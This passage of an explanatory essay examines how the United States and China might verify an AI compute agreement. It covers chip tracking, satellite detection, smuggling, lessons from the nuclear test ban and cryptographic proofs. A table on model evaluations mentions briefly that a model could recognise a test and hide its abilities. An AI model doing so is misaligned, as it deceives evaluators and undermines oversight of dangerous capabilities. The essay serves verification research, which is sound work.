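Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could keep monitored chips within the rules by combining inspectors, cameras, sensors, features on the chips and re-running of computations. If doubts remained, the operator could switch off the chips while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. Cutting the power to a building stops every chip in it. A lower cap would raise costs by adding sites and owners to watch, but inspectors could still check each chip in the same way.

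This is convincing for chips that are off but probably too optimistic for chips that are running, because A can tolerate less unexplained chip time as the cap gets lower. The analysis also leaves out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because they come from few places. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and would stop production at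 any factory that inspectors could not monitor. As a last resort, they could halt all production of new AI chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could check a factory's reported output by estimating the most chips it could have made, based on its floor area or the number of its circuit-printing machines. Old chips would be harder to trace because they have already left the factory and may have changed hands several times since.

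This kind of tracking can still work under a lower cap, though a thief would need to steal fewer chips to break the agreement. If the cap fell far enough, a secret chip factory might become practical. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. If tracking worked, A and B would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

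### What satellites can find

Large AI data centres stand out mainly because they have to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They confirmed that the buildings there were data centres by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

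Images can also show how large a site is. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

Smaller sites look much more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times as large have them. The table shows how the visible signs fade as sites get smaller, and how long each site would take to train a model if each H100 did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

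| H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and an intelligence agency may be able to find smaller sites. But Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, so satellites may miss some larger sites even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI expects this design to become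 less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

### How low a cap can go

A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would have to run for most of a year to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which would give A time to look for other evidence. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, A would have three days. A site a tenth as large, which would look like any mid-sized commercial building from above, could exceed the lower cap in a month.

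A cap of 10^25 falls in between, since 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days. Satellites can therefore support a cap of around 10^26 or higher, but a much lower cap would require A to know where nearly all of B's chips are before the agreement starts.

These figures assume that B is not trying to hide anything. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think A cannot fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The upper end of that range would be hard to hide, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. But with a site of that size, B could violate even its promise to A in about ten months. B could also link several smaller sites, so the total number of hidden chips matters as well as the size of the largest site.

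The cap may have to fall over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. A site with 10,000 chips could then train it in three days.

More efficient chips add to the problem, because satellites reveal cooling equipment rather than computing power. Scher and Thiergart's figure implies that 10 megawatts can run about 7,700 H100s. At Colossus 2, the same power already supports almost 12,000 H100 equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimates. If satellites keep missing sites below 10 megawatts, B will be able to hide more and more computing power in each one.

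### Heat, power bills, customs forms and insiders

Arms-control experts use the term "national technical means" for ways a state can watch another without its consent, such as satellites. Wasil and colleagues use it more broadly for five of their ten methods: images from above, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The other five require the state being watched to admit inspectors, or chipmakers to build features into their products.

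**Satellite and heat images.** The IAEA routinely compares satellite images with what states have told it about their nuclear activities, and uses the images to plan inspections. Infrared images could be particularly useful for AI, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that A and B promise not to interfere with each other's observation, as in the START nuclear treaties. Drones and aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but B can keep them out of its airspace.

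**Power records** have exposed other false claims. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to look for exaggeration. A data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A 10-megawatt data centre would therefore stand out from an office building, but not from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to check. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

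A would need B's electricity companies to cooperate, or spies to obtain their records. B could also generate power off the grid. The records are most useful when combined with images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 megawatts all night would deserve a closer look.

**Customs data** can show that a country is importing more AI chips than its declared data centres need. The importing and exporting countries may also record different amounts for the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, and the totals do not show which buildings the servers went to.

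Records of individual shipments give more detail but catch much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips inside larger contracts. It says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

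**Financial intelligence** relies on banks to report suspicious payments. American banks already do this to combat money laundering, and in the early 2010s one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks could similarly flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Baker and colleagues would also look at the suppliers of other specialised equipment, since a data centre needs much more than chips.

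**Insiders** may know about a site even if no image or payment looks suspicious. But small sites have fewer insiders, so A would be most likely to hear about large sites, which are also the easiest to see from above.

Each of these methods can give A reason to suspect a building, but the building may turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would usually have to go inside to find out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request this kind of visit, called a challenge inspection, at short notice. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check declared data centres for hidden rooms. If B refused entry to a suspicious building, A could place sensors nearby to detect vibrations from cooling machinery, but these sensors would not help A search a whole country.

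### Known owners, unknown locations

Sales records account for far more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. These chip counts are probably in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100 equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world's total.

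The share of the world's AI computing capacity that Epoch AI has located has risen quickly. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of that capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database still lacks many sites below 100 megawatts, and a single site of that size could hold tens of thousands of H100s. It also depends heavily on news reports, company statements and building permits, which a government hiding a data centre would not provide.

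Coverage is weakest in China, where American inspectors would need it most. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, partly because little information is public. Chinese inspectors would have more public information about American sites but also many more chips to account for, since about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

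Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a specific company, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to other buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million untraced. If B gathered a million H100 equivalents in one place, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a month. But that data centre would be almost as powerful as Colossus 2, and satellites would very probably find it. Dozens of smaller sites would be a more realistic worry.

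A chip's buyer may no longer have it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It generally counts a chip when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be when the chip reaches the company that assembles the server. It does not include smuggled chips in China's total, so a chip smuggled into China may still appear under its original buyer.

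The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how large the difference could be. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 chips are therefore unaccounted for, but this does not prove that they went to China.

### What smuggling says about tracking

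American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and a large number of chips have been smuggled past them. Epoch AI estimates that the total reaching China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, enough to fill 66 data centres with 10,000 H100 equivalents each.

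Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in court cases and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It also estimated the size of the black market from the number of sellers in China and how many chips each handled. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers whose paperwork described them as computer components (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026), but the shipment was worth $13 million, a tiny fraction of the gap of more than $3 billion in the trade records.

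The export-control record is evidence against the view that states could easily keep new chips under monitoring, but it is not a fair test of an agreement. Under export controls, nobody registers each chip at the factory and tracks it to its final location, and reselling a restricted chip is legal within China. If China joined an agreement, its government would have a duty to help with monitoring. The record is a better guide to what could happen if a state signed an agreement and then secretly helped smugglers. Because of past smuggling, there would also be a large stock of chips at the start of an agreement whose location foreign inspectors did not know.

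### Chips made in China

Records from TSMC and Nvidia would be little help in tracing the chips that China makes itself. So far, it makes few. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Inspectors could also track memory deliveries, since memory is scarce and foreign companies still make most of the supply. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes stockpiled and smuggled memory, so tracking new deliveries would miss part of what Huawei can use.

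Even a small share of world production can be a lot of compute under a fixed cap. Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or some 78,000 H100 equivalents, and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories even while those factories make only a few per cent of the world's AI compute. They might also have to track Chinese chips abroad. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) describes interest from the Malaysian government, which could become the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones.

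Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI compute, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. But a run of 10^26 FLOP takes the same number of old chips no matter how many new ones exist, and B could do more with its old chips if the cap fell. Wasil and colleagues suggest fitting old chips with monitoring devices or gradually retiring them, but A and B could do this only with the chips they had found.

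## What the nuclear test ban shows about expert panels and verification

In the 1950s, governments considering a ban on nuclear tests did not know whether anyone could detect a test deep underground, a problem similar to the search for hidden data centres. They sent scientists to study the question before the diplomats began to negotiate, and a treaty banning all tests took another 38 years.

### A network designed around one explosion

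By 1958, fallout from atmospheric tests had given both superpowers a reason to discuss a ban. The United States wanted a control system before a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, initially refused because he considered a test ban a political matter, but later agreed. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the Americans expected the talks to explore whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets saw them as a formality on the way to one.

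Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Deep underground tests were harder, because their only distant trace is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

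The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons) would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 and wanted to use existing earthquake stations to monitor underground tests. Western experts objected that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

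William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unidentified events a year for inspectors to visit. They would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres for each one, according to the experts' report as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*.

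The conference adopted a version of Penney's plan and called an effective control system technically feasible. But the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. They also left open who would order inspections. The West wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

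### How the same data divided the scientists

The diplomats began work on 31 October 1958. The United States carried out several more underground tests that month, and in January 1959 its delegates reported that the proposed network could not reliably identify explosions smaller than about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an American government seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like a five-kiloton explosion. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledges the limits of such a small sample of tests.

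Detecting tests looked even harder after Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a method called decoupling, could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The American panel on seismic improvement thought a tenfold reduction in the explosion's apparent size was more likely.

Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 and split entirely along national lines, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, recounts. They disagreed even about how the size of an explosion, Y kilotons, relates to its seismic magnitude, M:

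American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas for converting an explosion's yield to seismic magnitude agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference led the Americans to expect 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets expected 3,000.

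Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. On the American side, Latter opposed a test ban and Hans Bethe supported one, yet both defended the decoupling theory. With so few data, scientists could reasonably disagree about which measurements to trust, and each side was more willing to trust those that suited its government.

Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s measurements had shown that almost none did. The Geneva experts' method worked badly, because background noise often hides the first movement of the ground. In the early 1960s seismologists found a better method, which relies on explosions producing much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes of similar strength. Richards and Zavales conclude that Penney's network,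 which nobody built, would have performed about ten times better than negotiators had thought necessary.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting 30% of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviets, who feared that inspectors would spy, wanted a number based on politics, and by 1961 they were offering three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans came down to between eight and ten. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 they were asking for seven and Khrushchev was still offering three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than results from seismology.

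The two sides were four inspections apart, and they also disagreed about procedures and about how many automatic stations to place on Soviet territory. Even if they had agreed on the number of inspections, a complete ban would probably not have had enough votes in the US Senate.

In July 1963 negotiators agreed on a narrower treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each state could detect the others' tests from outside their territory. It required no inspections and did not cover underground tests. Fallout fell sharply, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. An AI agreement could fail in a similar way if it covered only the training runs that cloud companies can easily report.

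### Twenty years of joint trials

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how the Geneva disarmament committee created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, with members from both Cold War blocs and from non-aligned countries. The group had to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres to analyse it.

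The group divided the data into two levels. Stations would routinely send a short summary of each signal, including its time and strength, and would send the full recording only when someone asked about a particular event. In a 1984 trial, countries exchanged summaries, mainly over the links that weather services used. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The largest trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000. More than 50 countries took part, and a prototype centre in Arlington catalogued 99,212 events.

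Negotiations on a complete ban finally began in 1994. Under the negotiating mandate, as published by the Acronym Institute, delegates were to take the group's work into account. The 1996 treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The software from Arlington later moved to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the network is operating.

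VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. The group could continue its research while negotiations were stalled, and its official status gave governments a reason to pay for stations and tests. VERTIC, a British nonprofit, was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament, so it had some reason to describe this one favourably.

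The group gave negotiators a system that many countries had already tested together, whereas in 1959 the scientists had argued over measurements that one side had made with its own instruments. But the group could not create the political will for a treaty. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet negotiators did not complete a treaty for almost another 30 years.

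### How much detection is enough

No treaty can guarantee that every violation will be detected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has applied much the same test as UNIDIR, which is that it must be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. Under the 10^27 FLOP promise, B would break the rule with a run of 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP, but A might reasonably care much more about detecting a run five times the limit before it finished.

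States still have to decide which violations are significant. In 1962 an American panel estimated that a proposed monitoring system could detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock. Its chairman, Paul Nitze, said that smaller tests would let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design. States also need to have a response to violations ready. Ifft, writing about lessons from past agreements, calls this response probably the weakest part of verification and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

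Inspectors do not have to visit every suspicious event to deter cheating. By August 1962, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 15 a year, including any secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If an inspection always recognises a test, the chance of catching at least one is:

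| Secret tests | 3 inspections a year | 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a single year | 20% | 47% |
| Three, in a single year | 52% | 88% |
| One a year for five years | 67% | 96% |

A state might risk one test under either quota, but a weapons programme usually needs a series, and the risk of being caught grows with each test. Even with only the three inspections the Soviets offered, a state that kept cheating for five years would have had just a one-in-three chance of escaping detection.

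These figures are too high if inspectors can miss a test. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article that the CIA later released, Scoville warns that proof might require drilling hundreds of feet down for radioactive debris. If inspectors recognised a test only half the time, the five-year chances would fall to 41% and 74%. A well-hidden explosion might also never appear on the list of suspicious events. On the other hand, inspectors would not choose at random if some events looked more suspicious than others.

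The number of unidentified events matters as much as the inspection quota. With 100 such events a year, seven inspections would have a 7% chance of finding a single test.

### Advice from arms control for AI

In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, drew three warnings from this history in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was building, but would not limit what either could build.

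Daley warns first that openness conflicts with secrecy. A country measuring another's training run might also learn how quickly the other can mobilise its chips and which of its sites are used for national-security work. Second, better analysis makes this conflict worse. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the country receiving them could keep them until a future AI system could extract more from them. Third, politicians decide what counts as adequate verification, so opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

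Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. If B restricts access because it fears spying, A becomes less certain, A's politicians demand more access, and B's fear grows. To slow this cycle, Daley would have engineers measure what information each monitoring method leaks and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected. Specialists would also test possible ways to cheat, so that any demand for more access would need evidence.

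The test ban supports only part of this argument. Soviet leaders feared spying, and American opponents of the ban exploited the possibility of decoupling. But the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven while seismology was improving, so better monitoring can also reduce the need for access. Seismic monitoring could do this partly because seismic waves reach stations in other countries. Most of the proposed AI monitors would be inside B's own data centres, where Daley's concern is stronger.

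*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 newsletter essay by Panda and James McKeon, advises people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. Decoupling is a good example of why. An American project to test it needed a cavity for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons. By 1965 the project had spent more than the planned $3.2 million without starting to build the cavity, even though it did not need to hide the work.

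The essay also stresses definitions, which caused trouble in the test ban talks. In 1960 both sides were prepared to exempt underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so the same limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviets. A limit in FLOP could be similarly uneven unless negotiators specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths.

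Panda also recommends starting technical work before a political opening appears, assembling technical advisers and setting up an exchange of verification experts. An exchange would cost little, and the Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. But the 1959 meeting suggests that discussion alone may not be enough. American and Chinese engineers would probably learn more by testing the same monitor on the same chips than by debating each other's results. Even then, Panda expects the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons.

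### How far the comparison holds

An underground nuclear explosion sends a seismic signal abroad whether or not the host country consents. In December 1961, stations in Japan and Sweden detected a three-kiloton test in New Mexico. An AI training run sends out no such signal, so even if satellites find the data center, other countries need the host's cooperation to learn what the chips are computing.

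Chips also have many lawful uses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not suit it. Permitted AI training involves trade secrets that need protecting, a problem seismologists did not face when distinguishing bombs from earthquakes.

The physics of explosions also stayed the same while seismologists improved their instruments, whereas AI software changes quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall by a factor of about 240 in five years, so a compute limit could be out of date before a long series of trials finished. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Daley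 therefore wants short rounds of testing that experts can revise, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

AI development is somewhat more like nuclear testing when its hardware is concentrated. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a large training run can last for months, so inspectors could arrive while it was still going on. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer or a weapon.

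The comparison is therefore fairly good for large data centres that B has declared, but weaker for hidden ones. If satellite images and power records left A with 300 suspicious buildings, seven random visits a year would have about a 2% chance of finding the one that held a secret data centre. A small quota of inspections looked useful in 1963 because seismologists had cut the list of suspicious events to about a dozen. AI inspectors would need a similarly short list of buildings.

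## The 2026 paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Most research on verifying AI agreements comes from Western institutions, so Chinese officials could easily dismiss it as an American design. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how far the United States and China can cooperate on verification.

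The 12 authors do not speak for either government. They offer the paper as an aid to dialogue and say that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. The Safe AI Forum published the paper. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* describes the forum as an American nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. The paper is also linked to earlier Western work through one of its authors, Saad Siddiqui, who was affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025.

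Shih and colleagues argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. Each side would still need a way to see that the other had applied the brakes.

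### From a goal to a claim that inspectors can check

Part of the paper is about turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Chinese President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Almost any government could agree to that, but no inspector could show that a government had broken the promise.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes a more specific rule among its sample rules for an agreement between the United States and China. Developers would have to get each AI system onto an approved list before using it, even internally. A system might qualify by passing a standard set of evaluations.

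Suppose A and B adopt this rule because neither wants anyone to use a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A could then check three claims about B:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model with this fingerprint took the agreed test | A signed record from the chips that ran the test | The model recognised the test and hid its abilities |
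| It scored below the agreed danger limit | The result in the same record | The test left out an important skill |
| B's chips run only models on the approved list | Records from B's data centres, with samples re-run | B has chips that it did not declare |

The first two claims concern a single event, so A could settle them with one good record. The third is much harder because it covers everything all of B's chips do. But without it the other two would be nearly useless, since B could test one model and use another.

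Each claim is also narrower than the goal, since all three could be true even if B's model helped somebody make a weapon in a way the test did not cover. A and B would therefore have to update the tests and agree on who may do so. They would also have to define "use", because if twenty engineers try out a new model overnight, B may call it testing while A calls it deployment.

Other sample rules are much easier or much harder to check. One calls for a summit on AI safety every year or two, and anyone can see whether the leaders attended. Another would forbid uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. That rule is hard to divide into claims because the offence often depends on what the user intends to do with an ordinary piece of text.

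*A system overview* predicts that the rules negotiators consider will depend largely on how well the parties can verify them. This is sensible, but negotiators could choose a rule because it is easy to measure, even if another would do more to prevent harm.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The methods that other researchers have studied fit these headings roughly as follows:

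| Approach | What A has to trust | What B reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: audits, inspections, interviews | The people who do the checking | Whatever those people see | Usable now, but weak against a state that lies well |
| Proof: cryptographic evidence about a computation | The mathematics and the software | The result, and little else | Practical for small computations, too costly for a frontier training run |
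| Infrastructure: features in chips, sensors, secure data centres | The equipment and whoever made it | Little, unless the equipment has a flaw | Simple sensors are at the testing stage, and strong protection against a state is years away |

An advantage of oversight is that both countries already have laws or initiatives for auditing AI developers, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The governments could exchange their auditors' findings, which would reveal few secrets, but each would have to trust an agency of the other government. Joint teams of auditors would be more convincing and would see more.

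Infrastructure could reduce the need to trust people, but each country would have to trust chips the other designed. The network taps and power sensors in the "six layers" report avoid part of this problem because they work outside the chip.

The approaches complement each other because each is strong where another is weak. In the example above, a cryptographic proof could show that B's model got a certain score. Sensors and signed records could help show that B's chips were not running some other model, and an interview might reveal a model that B had left out of its records.

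### How a proof can hide its data

According to a Lawfare article, cryptography allows one party to run agreed code on its private data so that the other can be certain the result is valid without seeing the data. A small example shows how this works.

Let B's model consist of two secret weights, 3 and 5. A supplies the input 2 and 4, and the model multiplies and adds:

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

B wants to prove that the answer is 26 without revealing the weights. All the arithmetic in the proof uses remainders after division by 101, so 110 becomes 9.

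1. B picks two random numbers, 40 and 60, to use as a mask. It sends A commitments to the weights and to the mask, which fix these numbers without revealing them.
2. B announces the model's answer, 26. It also announces what the mask would give on the same input: 40 × 2 + 60 × 4 = 320, which leaves 17.
3. A picks a random challenge, say 10.
4. B multiplies each weight by 10, adds the mask and sends the results. The first is 3 × 10 + 40 = 70. The second is 5 × 10 + 60 = 110, which leaves 9.
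5. A puts 70 and 9 through the model's formula: 70 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 176, which leaves 75. If B told the truth, this should equal 10 times the model's answer plus the mask's answer: 10 × 26 + 17 = 277, which also leaves 75.

A must also check that B did not invent 70 and 9. B therefore uses a type of commitment that can be combined. A can use the commitments to the weights and the mask to calculate what a commitment to the masked numbers should be, and compare.

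If B had claimed that the answer was 27, the claim could have passed for at most one of the 101 possible challenges. Real systems replace 101 with a number dozens of digits long, so a false claim would almost never pass. The weights stay hidden because A does not know the mask, and so can learn nothing from the numbers 70 and 9 that it could not learn from the answer itself.

The answer can still reveal information about the weights. If A received the exact outputs for two suitable inputs, it could solve two equations to find both weights. B would therefore prefer to prove only that a score was below the limit, and would restrict how many tests A could run.

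A real model has billions of weights and performs many steps more complicated than multiplying and adding. A proof system turns every step into equations and links them so that each step's output is the next step's input. B can also calculate the challenge from its own earlier messages, using a function whose result it cannot predict or steer. This lets anyone check the proof later without exchanging messages with B.

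### Proof over promises

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for this kind of evidence in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong proposes that developers test a model's most troubling abilities before release, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records could show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the model's weights or data.

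That is right in principle, and a Chinese expert's support for it suggests that interest in verification is not confined to the West. But a proof that "something happened" can show that a model with certain weights gave certain answers, not that the questions were good or that B uses the same weights elsewhere. Dong also mentions proving mathematically that code written by a model does what the model claims. This works when someone can state exactly what the code should do, which is possible for a sorting program but much harder for an instruction such as "be safe".

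The main practical difficulty is that producing a proof takes many times more computing than the original work. AI chips are fast partly because they round numbers heavily, while a proof has to use much larger numbers to show that every rounding was correct.

The effect depends on the size of the computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the work it covers:

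| What B proves | Original work | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A 405-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 test questions | About 8 × 10^17 operations | Under 6 hours on 100 H100s |
| One segment of a training run | An hour on 1,000 H100s | Six weeks on the same chips |
| A complete training run | 6 × 10^26 operations | About 28 years on 1.7 million H100s |

The first row assumes about 1,000 words or parts of words for each question and answer, and two operations per weight for each word or part. All three rows assume that the chips work as fast on the proof as they do in training, though they would probably be slower.

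Because proofs take this much computing, B could prove the result of an important test but not the history of a whole model. Re-running a segment of training in a data centre that both sides guard takes only about as much computing as the original segment. For training, A and B would therefore have to choose between using far more computing for a proof and relying on a building they both trust. Better proof methods could change that choice, and governments could fund them without waiting for an agreement.

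### Research that rivals could share

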